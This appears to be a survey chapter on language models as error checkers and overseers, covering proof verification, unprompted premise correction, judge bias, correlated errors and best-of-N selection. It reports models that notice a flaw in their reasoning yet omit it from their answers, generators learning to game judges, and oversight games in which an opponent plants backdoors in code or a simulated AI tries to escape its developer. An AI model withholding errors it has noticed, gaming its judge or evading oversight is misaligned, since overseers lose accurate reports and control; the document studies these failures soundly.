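When Lee and colleagues instead told Qwen3-VL-32B to put known facts first, it also moved towards the chart, to +0.26. Its typical answer grew from 7 tokens (words or parts of words) to 212, and usually began by describing the chart. One began by listing countries' GDP figures year by year. The instruction to rely on memory led the model to write down the chart's data before answering, much as the extraction procedure does.

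## What asking and training add to a model's scrutiny

A model that misses an error may be unable to find it, or it may be able to find it but not look. The chart experiments gave some sign that models leave ability unused, since several answered better after writing down data they could already read. If a capable model leaves much of its ability to scrutinize unused, tests may understate how much of that ability comes with skill at the task, and a better prompt could bring it into use. If the model lacks the ability, it needs training or outside help.

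### Better prompts for small proof checkers

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Qwen3.5. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the models judged proofs of Olympiad-level problems that human experts had graded. The team used three prompts, ranging from an open-ended request for an analysis to a strict step-by-step procedure, and asked for each verdict three times.

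Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models differed more in consistency, the share of proofs that received the same verdict all three times, with the smaller models up to about 25% worse. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. On average, they did so 13.3 percentage points more often than the two leading models, while false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.

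Asking for more rigour did not solve this. Under the strict prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many sound ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by as much as 27.3 points. Rejecting nearly every proof doesn't show that a model can find errors, so the team then tested whether the small models could identify the right error.

The researchers first read the cases that the small models had missed and found two common patterns. Sometimes a model repeated a faulty step as though it had verified it. At other times it noticed a gap, filled it with its own argument, and credited the proof with that argument.

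The team then had Claude Code, a coding agent, write and revise proof-checking prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, using 140 flawed proofs. GPT-5 Mini had described the error in each proof with the help of a correct proof and a marking scheme, and a detection counted only if the checker's criticism matched that description. One of the 12 resulting prompts tells the checker to try repairing the proof and to reject it if it needs repairs, which uses the checker's habit of filling gaps to test the proof. The checker found the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs with at least one of the prompts, and in 108 with the strictest prompt alone.

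These figures probably exaggerate the unused ability. Twelve attempts offer more chances to succeed than one, and the team counted successes on the same proofs it had used to develop the prompts. Some prompts also contain mathematical hints, such as a warning, with a counterexample, about false claims on the sizes of the pieces left after cutting an edge of a tree-shaped network. A checker that needed this hint may also have lacked some of the mathematics. Rejecting a proof whenever the checker objected under any of the 12 prompts would not be practical, because it rejected up to 37.3% of sound proofs under a single prompt, and the combined false alarm rate would be at least as high.

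Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search for a combination of prompts that also accepts sound proofs. The resulting checker reads each proof 12 times, five times with a general prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts. It rejects the proof if it finds a fault in five or more readings.

Voting can combine weak verdicts into a more accurate one. Suppose each reading objects to 60% of flawed proofs and 20% of sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 70%. If the readings were independent, rejecting every proof that at least five of the 12 objected to would reject 94% of flawed proofs and 7% of sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 93%. Real readings share mistakes, so voting improves accuracy less. Voting cannot help if each reading is as likely to object to a sound proof as to a flawed one, so any gain means the single verdicts already contained some information about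 correctness.

On one dataset, the combination raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. It reduced both missed errors and false alarms, so it did more than make the models stricter. It also helped all four small models, although the team had tuned it on only one of them.

With this help, small models sometimes matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, those two models had only one reading per verdict, and they might also have improved with 12. The study supports the view that weaker checkers have unused ability, but it doesn't show that the strongest models have less of it.

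### When nobody mentions an error

Those checkers knew that they were judging a proof, but models also encounter errors during other work, when nobody has asked them to check. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 1,200 mathematics problems. In one, half of a library's 50 books are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but another sentence gives the German share as 20%. Fifteen models received each flawed problem twice, once as an ordinary question and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. The table shows how often seven of them reported the flaw.

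| Model | Not told to check | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.2% | 53.5% |

All 15 models found far more flaws when told to check than they mentioned unasked. The rank correlation between the two rates is only about 0.1, so how often a model objects unasked is a poor guide to how many flaws it can find. Size also made a larger difference, in percentage points, when models were told to check. Between the 8-billion and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, without extended reasoning, the rate rose from 59.9% to 70.0% when the models were told to check and from 20.6% to 24.7% when they were not.

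Some models noticed a flaw in a problem but did not report it. In one problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the amount is also given as 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 returned to this contradiction several times in its reasoning, then settled on 182 and gave a total without mentioning the conflict.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) measured how often models that can read images notice a flaw in a task but don't mention it in their answer. GPT-4o identified the problem in its reasoning in 40.9% of cases, but in its final answer in only 17.7%. Open models had almost no such gap, which suggests that they mostly failed to notice the problem.

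More recent models also let false statements pass. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises, each presented both alone and inside a routine task. In one task, the model had to summarise the speech Einstein gave on receiving the Nobel Prize for relativity, although he won the prize for other work. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the premises when they were presented alone and 10.0% when they were inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus's from 98.7% to 79.7%.

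These drops overstate how often a user would get no correction. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so a model that stayed silent was partly following instructions. The team also tried up to ten versions of the task for each premise, and failing to correct the premise once seems to have been enough to count as a failure. A model that corrected a premise 80% of the time would correct it in all of ten independent tries only 11% of the time.

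Chen, Lin and colleagues conclude that the models register the error internally and then suppress the correction. Their evidence is that Qwen3.5-9B assigned about the same probability to the words of each false premise in both settings. But it would probably do the same with true sentences, which the team did not test. A model can also assign a low probability to a sentence that is true.

An intervention gives better evidence. The team calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity when it corrected a premise and when it didn't, then added that difference while the model was answering. On premises that Qwen3.5-9B had previously failed to correct, this raised the correction rate from 0% to 58.2%, compared with 20.5% for an instruction to check facts. In a smaller test, adding a random direction instead produced a correction rate of only 10%. The model therefore had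 some ability to correct these premises. But the test contained only false premises, so the model may have just become more inclined to object. The intervention also reduced its accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 77.6% to 61.0%.

### Long documents and false alarms

The mathematics problems were short, so a model looking for an error had little to search. A research paper has much more. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed conference papers containing 145 planted errors, such as an abstract that gave a different number from the results section. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to compare the abstract, results, tables and figures.

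Asking the models to look for errors nearly doubled detection, but they still missed 78% of the errors. Neither model found any reversed trend under the ordinary prompt. The models are fairly old, but the difference from short problems fits the results for research agents, where checkers caught more errors when they judged only the affected step. A checker given only a general instruction to look for errors still has to work out which of a paper's hundreds of statements to compare.

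A warning can also make a model object to sound work, much as asking for a fix made code reviewers reject correct programs more often. Most studies of unprompted detection cannot measure this. Li and colleagues gave their models a sound version of every problem, but none of their four measures includes false alarms. Alharbi does report one kind of invention. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

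*MedPhysBench* (2026) tests models on medical physics calculations, half of which contain planted errors. Showing only the result of a calculation raised some models' detection rates, but mostly because they flagged more calculations overall, both correct and incorrect. If only 1% of calculations were wrong, at most 9% of those flagged by each of seven models would contain a real error.

Even a follow-up question can make a model doubt a correct verdict. In a small case study, *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), one model found three of five planted errors in laboratory reports immediately and the other two after a follow-up question. After the same question, it became uncertain about the sound report, which it had first accepted. When then explicitly asked to audit every line, it accepted the sound report again but found no further errors.

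*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that relabelling an error so that it appears to come from someone else can also affect whether a model openly corrects it. The experiment used only wrong steps, so it could not measure how often relabelling would lead a model to "correct" a right one. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), strengthening an internal signal associated with self-criticism modestly raised accuracy on ordinary reasoning problems, but the models could also revise reasoning that was already right.

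### Theorem provers as judges

Training can show whether one skill causes the other, which comparisons between existing models cannot. To examine the effect of specialised training, *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested models that their developers had trained to write proofs in Lean alongside general models and models trained to judge answers. Each of 250 pairs contained a correct Lean proof and a flawed alternative. There were five kinds of flawed alternative: a tiny change, misleading comments, Python code in place of a Lean proof, a typical model mistake, and a long, elaborate but faulty argument.

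Each model judged the two proofs in both orders and scored only if it was right both times, so random guessing would earn 25%. The best specialised prover reached 24.4% and several others scored below 10%, while the judge models mostly scored between 25% and 44%. Claude Opus 4.5, a general model that had also written the flawed versions, reached 59.8%.

Ulusan and colleagues suggest three reasons for the provers' poor results. The provers learned from correct proofs and had little practice at identifying errors, writing a proof may require different skills from finding an error in one, and judge models may have learned general habits of evaluation from varied examples. These explanations are plausible, but the detailed scores suggest that specialised training may also have damaged the provers' ability to follow the judging instructions.

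| Model | Trained mainly as | Right in both orders | Average of the two orders | Python pairs | Other four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General model | 59.8% | 77.4% | 72% | 52.0% |
| Selene-1-70B | Judge | 44.4% | 55.2% | 96% | 31.5% |
| LMUnit-72B | Judge | 36.8% | 53.6% | 94% | 22.5% |
| CompassJudger-14B | Judge | 35.2% | 47.2% | 100% | 19.0% |
| Gödel-V2-32B | Prover | 24.4% | 35.8% | 46% | 19.0% |
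| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Prover | 9.4% | 52.4% | 48% | 17.5% |

The last two columns also require the right choice in both orders. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's scores in those columns are too high to be consistent with its overall score of 9.4%, so its figures need particular caution.

That model failed in large part because it nearly always chose whichever proof came first. It chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when that proof came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy was close to chance, as was that of the three judge models in the table.

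The judges beat the provers mainly by rejecting Python programs. Without the pairs that included Python, CompassJudger-14B and Gödel-V2-32B had the same score, and Selene was the only one of these judges and provers to beat the 25% expected from guessing. Recognising that a Python program is not a Lean proof takes attention to the task, but hardly any skill at following a proof.

Some scores are too low to be failures of judgment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that is neither a prover nor a judge, scored 0%, and its outcomes for the two orders agreed 98.4% of the time. If it had chosen the flawed proof almost every time, reversing its answers would produce a nearly perfect judge. More likely, it rarely gave an answer the scoring program could use. One of the judge models, Skywork-Critic-8B, scored 0% when it rated each proof separately but 22% when it compared pairs, so the format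 of the task affects judges too.

The provers' loss of the ability to follow instructions therefore probably explains part of the result, but a lack of practice with errors may also contribute. Separating the two would require comparing each prover with the model its developers started from, which FormalRewardBench does not do. It shows that these provers are unsuitable as judges in their current form, but not that learning to prove theorems leaves a model no better at following a proof.

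### Training the same model to solve or to check

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares training models to solve problems with training them to check their own solutions. The team trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems. One copy earned rewards for right answers. The other earned rewards only for judging correctly whether its own solutions were right, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch. The team then had every copy check solutions by a different model and solve problems from six benchmarks.

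| Starting model | Checking accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to check | Solving accuracy after training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

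Training models to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's checking, made the middle one's worse, and improved the largest one's by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training to check did. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that better solving does not bring better checking, which fits the two smaller models better than the largest. They report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether a model caught more errors or merely accepted more solutions.

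Skill transferred more consistently from checking to solving. Models trained to check answers, with no reward for solving problems, solved about as many as models trained to solve them, and the largest used about a quarter as much text. The latent-solver model offers a simple explanation. If a model checks answers by solving the problem, rewarding correct verdicts indirectly rewards correct solutions. Rewarding correct answers does much less to encourage careful reading of someone else's work.

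The gain in solving looks smaller when the trained model is compared with the original. Training the smallest model to check raised its accuracy on four benchmarks by 0 to 3.4 points when its most common answer across 32 attempts at each problem was scored. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked slightly better overall and raised the largest model's average accuracy on single answers to 40.3%. These results all come from small models working on mathematics, so they don't show whether a much stronger model would gain as much.

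### Checking the checker's criticisms

A checker rewarded only for correct verdicts can earn full marks by rejecting a flawed proof for a fault that doesn't exist. OpenAI faced a related problem in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. People planted bugs in programs, described them and rated the model's criticisms. CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also invented more problems. Later projects replaced much of the human rating with automatic rewards, which made it more important to test the criticisms themselves.

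Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built such a test into the training of a proof checker. Their method has five steps:

1. **Collect graded proofs.** A model wrote proofs for problems from a set of 17,503, mostly from competitions. Experts gave a sample of the proofs 1 for a complete argument, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.
2. **Train the checker.** The checker lists a proof's faults and then gives a score. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts', provided that it follows the required format.
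3. **Check the criticisms.** Experts graded the checker's written analyses, and the team used these grades to train a second checker. This one judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The first checker's reward is now multiplied by the second one's rating, so the right score for an invented reason can earn nothing.
4. **Train the generator.** The generator writes a proof and an analysis of its own work. The checker's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the analysis make up 24%.
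5. **Label harder proofs automatically.** The checker reads each new proof many times, and the second checker confirms or rejects the faults it reports. A proof gets a low score if enough analyses with confirmed faults support it, and full marks if no reading finds a genuine fault. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. The new labels then help train a better checker.

The fourth step rewards the generator for assessing its own proofs accurately. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the generator correctly describes its faults and 0 if the generator rates it perfect. A sound proof with an accurate analysis scores 1. Before this training, the generator tended to label its own proofs correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws in them.

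Checking the criticisms raised their average quality from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately the first checker scored proofs. The second checker supplied both the training reward and the quality scores, so part of the rise may come from the first checker learning to satisfy it. The team found that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, and it used no human labels in the last two rounds. This was possible partly because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, as with bugs in code.

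The final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. Experts graded these proofs. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Better checking guided the search for solutions, but the team trained the system to write and check proofs together and did not measure how much checking alone contributed. Training also does not penalize the generator for a kind of error that the checker consistently misses.

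### Carry-over to other fields

DeepSeek tested its system only on mathematical proofs. Evidence from other fields is thinner, and most of it measures whether answers improved, not whether the checker caught more errors. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model partly on criticising code. This practice at criticism also improved how well the model solved logic puzzles and similar problems, which the training had not covered. It scored 6.1 points higher on them than the original model and 4.0 points higher than a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

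*RefCritic* (2025) tested whether a critic trained on mathematics could help with other work. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 51.0% of programming problems without criticism, 52.4% after revising its programs using its own untrained criticism, and 54.1% using the trained critic's. On graduate-level science questions, using the trained critic to help choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 61.6% to 65.1%, while untrained criticism lowered it to 60.6%. The trained critic helped with both kinds of work, but less than it did in mathematics.

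A model's judgments may improve its work even if it has not been trained as a judge. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to write stories and had a frozen copy of the original compare them in pairs. The model in training earned rewards for the stories the copy preferred, and the team added new criteria one at a time. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. The same method improved answers to health questions.

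The order of the criteria mattered because a generator can learn to get higher scores from its judge without improving. When the team applied a complete, fixed set of criteria from the start, the scores kept rising but the stories soon stopped getting better.

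## Choosing and testing a model as an overseer

A team choosing a model to check an AI agent's work will usually find many scores for how well the candidates solve problems but few for how well they check work. A high problem-solving score is a good reason to test a model as a checker, but the team can't predict from that score alone what share of the agent's errors the model will miss. That share also depends on which model made the errors, what evidence the checker can see and how readily it flags problems.

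### The case for the most capable model

When a checker sees only an answer, its own ability to solve the problem limits how well it can judge, so a stronger model can potentially judge better. Stronger models also seem to raise better objections. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had two open models flag errors in the steps of customer-service and coding agents, and professional annotators decided whether each flag was right. Agreement with the annotators improved when the model was more capable or reasoned for longer. About 88% of the best model's flags pointed to a real error, and about 65% also explained the error correctly.

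The annotators reviewed only the steps that a judge had flagged, so the study measures how often a judge's objections are right but not how many errors it misses. A judge that flagged only the most obvious errors could score very well.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested more directly whether general capability makes a model a better overseer. They used 14 models and four games, in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat it. Nearly every model played both roles in every game. The team rated each model separately in the two roles using Elo, the rating system from chess. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

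1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The team measured general capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which chatbot's answer is better.

| Game | The overseer's task | Side that gained more from general capability | Estimated success against an opponent 400 points ahead |
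|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group of players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program hides a planted fault | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer | Overseer | 9.4% |

Overseers improved with general capability in all four games, though only slightly in the code game. In that game, more capable opponents won more often because more of the faults they planted worked. The faults that worked were no harder to detect than those of weaker opponents, unlike the errors strong generators make in mathematics.

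### The fitted curves and their limits

Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to depend on general capability g in three stages:

- below a threshold g₁, the model can't really play, and its skill stays at a low level s₁;
- between g₁ and a second threshold g₂, its skill is s₁ + α(g − g₁);
- above g₂, the model has mastered the game and its skill stops rising.

The slope α is how many rating points a model gains in the game per point of general capability. Ratings in a simple counting game followed all three stages. For the oversight games, the team chose between the three-stage curve and simpler ones, such as a straight line, by weighing each one's fit against its number of parameters.

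The success rates in the table also assume that oversight can proceed in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every step must succeed. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched at equal capability, with α = 1 for both. An overseer 400 points behind succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points gives each step a 24% chance of success, but both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points at equal capability, a single 400-point step succeeds 50% of the time, while two 200-point steps both succeed 58% of the time. More steps therefore help only when the game favours the overseer at equal capability.

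The percentages are rough extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377 and no two were 400 points apart. The strongest model was an early 2025 version of GPT-4o. The debate result is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the code game, every program the overseer saw contained a planted fault, so an overseer that flagged everything would have won every time. The study supports the idea that capability helps an overseer, but the size of the benefit varied so much between games that capability cannot predict how well a model will oversee a new task.

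### When a smaller checker does better

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tested several open models on 300 real claims. For each claim, every model received the same evidence, mixed with passages about other claims, and judged whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. The table compares two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. Any verdict except "insufficient" counts as a decision.

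| Result | 9-billion model | 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 186 | 156 |
| Right decisions | 153 | 118 |
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 28 |
| Decisions after the team removed the relevant evidence | 43 | 21 |

The smaller model gave more correct verdicts, but the larger one was more cautious. One claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the men, the act and the sentence but did not include the men's names. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had. The larger one followed the instructions more literally and answered that the evidence was insufficient.

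Which of the two models is the better overseer depends on how bad a wrong decision is. Suppose a right decision earns one point and a wrong one loses w points. The smaller model then scores 153 − 50w and the larger one 118 − 28w, so the larger one is better when w is above about 1.6.

Specialised checkers have a clearer advantage in cost. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts without an explanation. The language models tested against them cost 16 to 357 times as much to run, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. Many of the other comparisons were inconclusive, so the results don't show that the two kinds of judge are equally accurate.

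Sending the cheap checker's least confident verdicts to a language model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the confidence thresholds using the correct labels. The language models helped little because they repeated 96.0% of one decision model's most confident errors, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. Some of these may not be real errors, since the judges could all have read the criteria more strictly than the human raters did.

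### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the first misses 200. If the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 20% of those 200, so 40 errors (4%) get past both. If it instead misses 60% of what the first missed, 120 errors (12%) get past both.

The second checker can still miss 20% of errors overall, because it may miss only 80 of the 800 that the first caught. Testing each checker separately would therefore not show whether the two together miss 4% or 12% of errors.

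Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure such overlap on multiple-choice questions. Simply counting how often two models agree would not work, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

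Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option, based on the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what two independent models would reach with the same accuracies, a₁ and a₂, on questions with k options:

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 65.3% of them. Suppose instead that two models with the same accuracy are both wrong on 12% of the questions, as in the example above, and choose the same wrong option on 8% of all questions. Both are then right on 72%, so they agree on 72% + 8% = 80%, and CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

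### Judges favour models like themselves

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark, without an answer key, free-text answers by 39 models. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real quality, because strong models resemble strong judges. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

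In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

A judge can show this favouritism without liking familiar writing. If it works out its own answer, it will accept wrong answers that match, which raises the endorsement rate in the latent-solver model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect by using one model's answers as the key for marking others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate models.

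### Does overlap grow with capability?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA values on both benchmarks. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in other data. Among 71 models, when two both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

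Shared training data is one possible explanation, but these studies do not establish the cause. Both studies compare errors with random choices among the wrong options, although some wrong options are more tempting than others. Wrong answer keys may also contribute, since two good models that gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. The data come from multiple-choice tests of models from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not hold for current models writing long proofs or reports.

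### Checkers from another family

The usual remedy for overlap is to use a checker from a different model family. Lu and colleagues found that checking helps most when the checker and generator come from different families. Even then, a checker accepted more wrong answers when its own written solutions resembled the generator's, so using a different family helps to the extent that its models solve problems differently.

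That may not be very far. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%), whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. This task probably exaggerates the problem, because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable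 readings that fewer people chose.

Pavlíček and colleagues found a case where two models from the same family had less similar errors than two from different families. They measured error consistency, which has the same form as CAPA but compares only whether each verdict is right. It was 0.52 between the two Qwen models and 0.78 between the larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma. The larger Qwen model and Gemma each judged the evidence insufficient for about half of the claims, so shared caution probably explains much of their overlap. Asking the smaller Qwen model five times and taking a majority vote raised its right verdicts from 186 to 196. A more elaborate procedure, in which models with different roles proposed and audited quotations, raised them to 195.

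The errors of some recent models appear to overlap less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the errors both models in a pair made, as a percentage of the errors either made, the models may still not be independent. Two independent checkers that are each wrong 20% of the time would both be wrong in 4% of cases, and at least one would be wrong in 36%, an overlap of 11%.

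Two checkers can also miss many of the same flaws even when their errors overlap little overall. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding tasks and often treated optional conditions as requirements. Its false alarms would rarely coincide with a lenient checker's errors, which would lower the overall overlap without reducing the number of flaws both missed. For oversight, the share of one checker's misses that the other also misses is a more useful measure.

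### The case for outside evidence

If all the available checkers share a blind spot, adding another checker or sending them only the cases on which they disagree will not remove it. Zhou and Lin (2026) tested this in *JuryProbe* with three small models and factual claims containing an altered number or name. All three models accepted the same false claim 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent when a number was wrong, and 18.1 times as often when a name was wrong.

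These multiples exaggerate the difference between the two cases, because the correlations between the models' misses were similar (0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names). A multiple can be large simply because misses are rare. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors, all three would miss 0.1% if their misses were independent, so an actual rate of 1.8% is 18 times as high.

When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference for each claim, no altered claim was accepted by all three. To save effort, a system can look up references only for the claims that a majority of the models would otherwise accept. This can never let through more false claims than majority voting without references, but it can reject more true ones, as happened when the references came from a simple keyword search instead of a trusted source.

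Evidence also has to be relevant. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant passages, one packet, for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, still mentioned a prank website called React 365. The smaller Qwen model, which was auditing quotations, accepted this real but unrelated quotation as refuting the claim.

The case for outside evidence is therefore strongest when the evidence settles the question directly, as a well-chosen test or a formal proof can. If the evidence is a retrieved document, the checker still has to judge what it shows.

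### Choosing the best of many outputs

A checker may also choose among outputs. The generator writes N answers to one problem, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove a simple result for the case where scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution:

expected gain = ρ × the expected highest of N standard normal values.

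Here ρ is the correlation between the checker's scores and true quality, and the gain is in standard deviations above the average output. The proof splits each output's quality into a part proportional to its score and a remainder independent of the score. Because of that independence, the remainder averages zero among the chosen outputs. The average gain therefore comes only from the part proportional to the score, and the size of that part depends on ρ.

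| Outputs to choose from | Gain with a perfect checker | Gain with ρ = 0.8 | Gain with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 |

With 10 outputs, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.8 helps about as much as generating ten times as many outputs. With 100, it helps more than a tenfold increase would. A checker with ρ = 0.5 would need to choose from nearly 600 outputs to match a perfect checker choosing from 10. The correlation ρ must be measured across outputs for the same problem, so that differences in difficulty between problems do not inflate it.

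Real scores often aren't normally distributed, which can make the formula badly wrong in either direction. Reddy and Karmakar tested language-model judges whose scores correlated only weakly with true quality (about 0.12). With 32 candidates, these judges still achieved 74% of what a perfect checker would, because they were good at picking out the best answers. A version of the result based on rank correlation predicted the judges' performance with a median error of about 4%.

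Choosing from more outputs can also make the result worse. In another experiment, a simple scorer rated short programs by their length and which instructions they contained. Quality peaked when the scorer chose from about 512 programs. When it chose from 2,048, the chosen programs matched only 10% of the required outputs, barely better than the 8% for random programs. Programs chosen by running them matched 83%.

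In a very large pool, the program with the highest score is likely to be one that the scorer overrates. This can happen even if the generator never tries to influence the scorer. In a larger set of possible programs, quality levelled off instead of declining.

### Which scores predict reliable evaluation

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested which measures of a judge's quality matter in practice. People labelled 931 recordings of AI agents operating phones as successes or failures. The team combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, then used each to estimate the agents' success rates.

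| Measure of the judge | Rank correlation with how well it ranked the agents | Rank correlation with its error in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | −0.79 |
| F1 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | −0.77 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.22 |

Balanced accuracy best predicted whether a judge's success rates were accurate, and F1 was slightly better at predicting whether its ranking was correct. Precision, the share of accepted runs that really succeeded, did not predict the ranking at all. A judge can have high precision while rejecting many successes.

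A short calculation explains why balanced accuracy matters. If a judge accepts a share a of successes and a share f of failures, an agent with a true success rate s appears to have a rate of sa + (1 − s)f. The measured gap between two agents is therefore

true gap × (a − f) = true gap × (2 × balanced accuracy − 1).

A true gap of 20 points between two agents appears as 16 points with a balanced accuracy of 90% and as 8 points with 70%, but the better agent still ranks higher in both cases.

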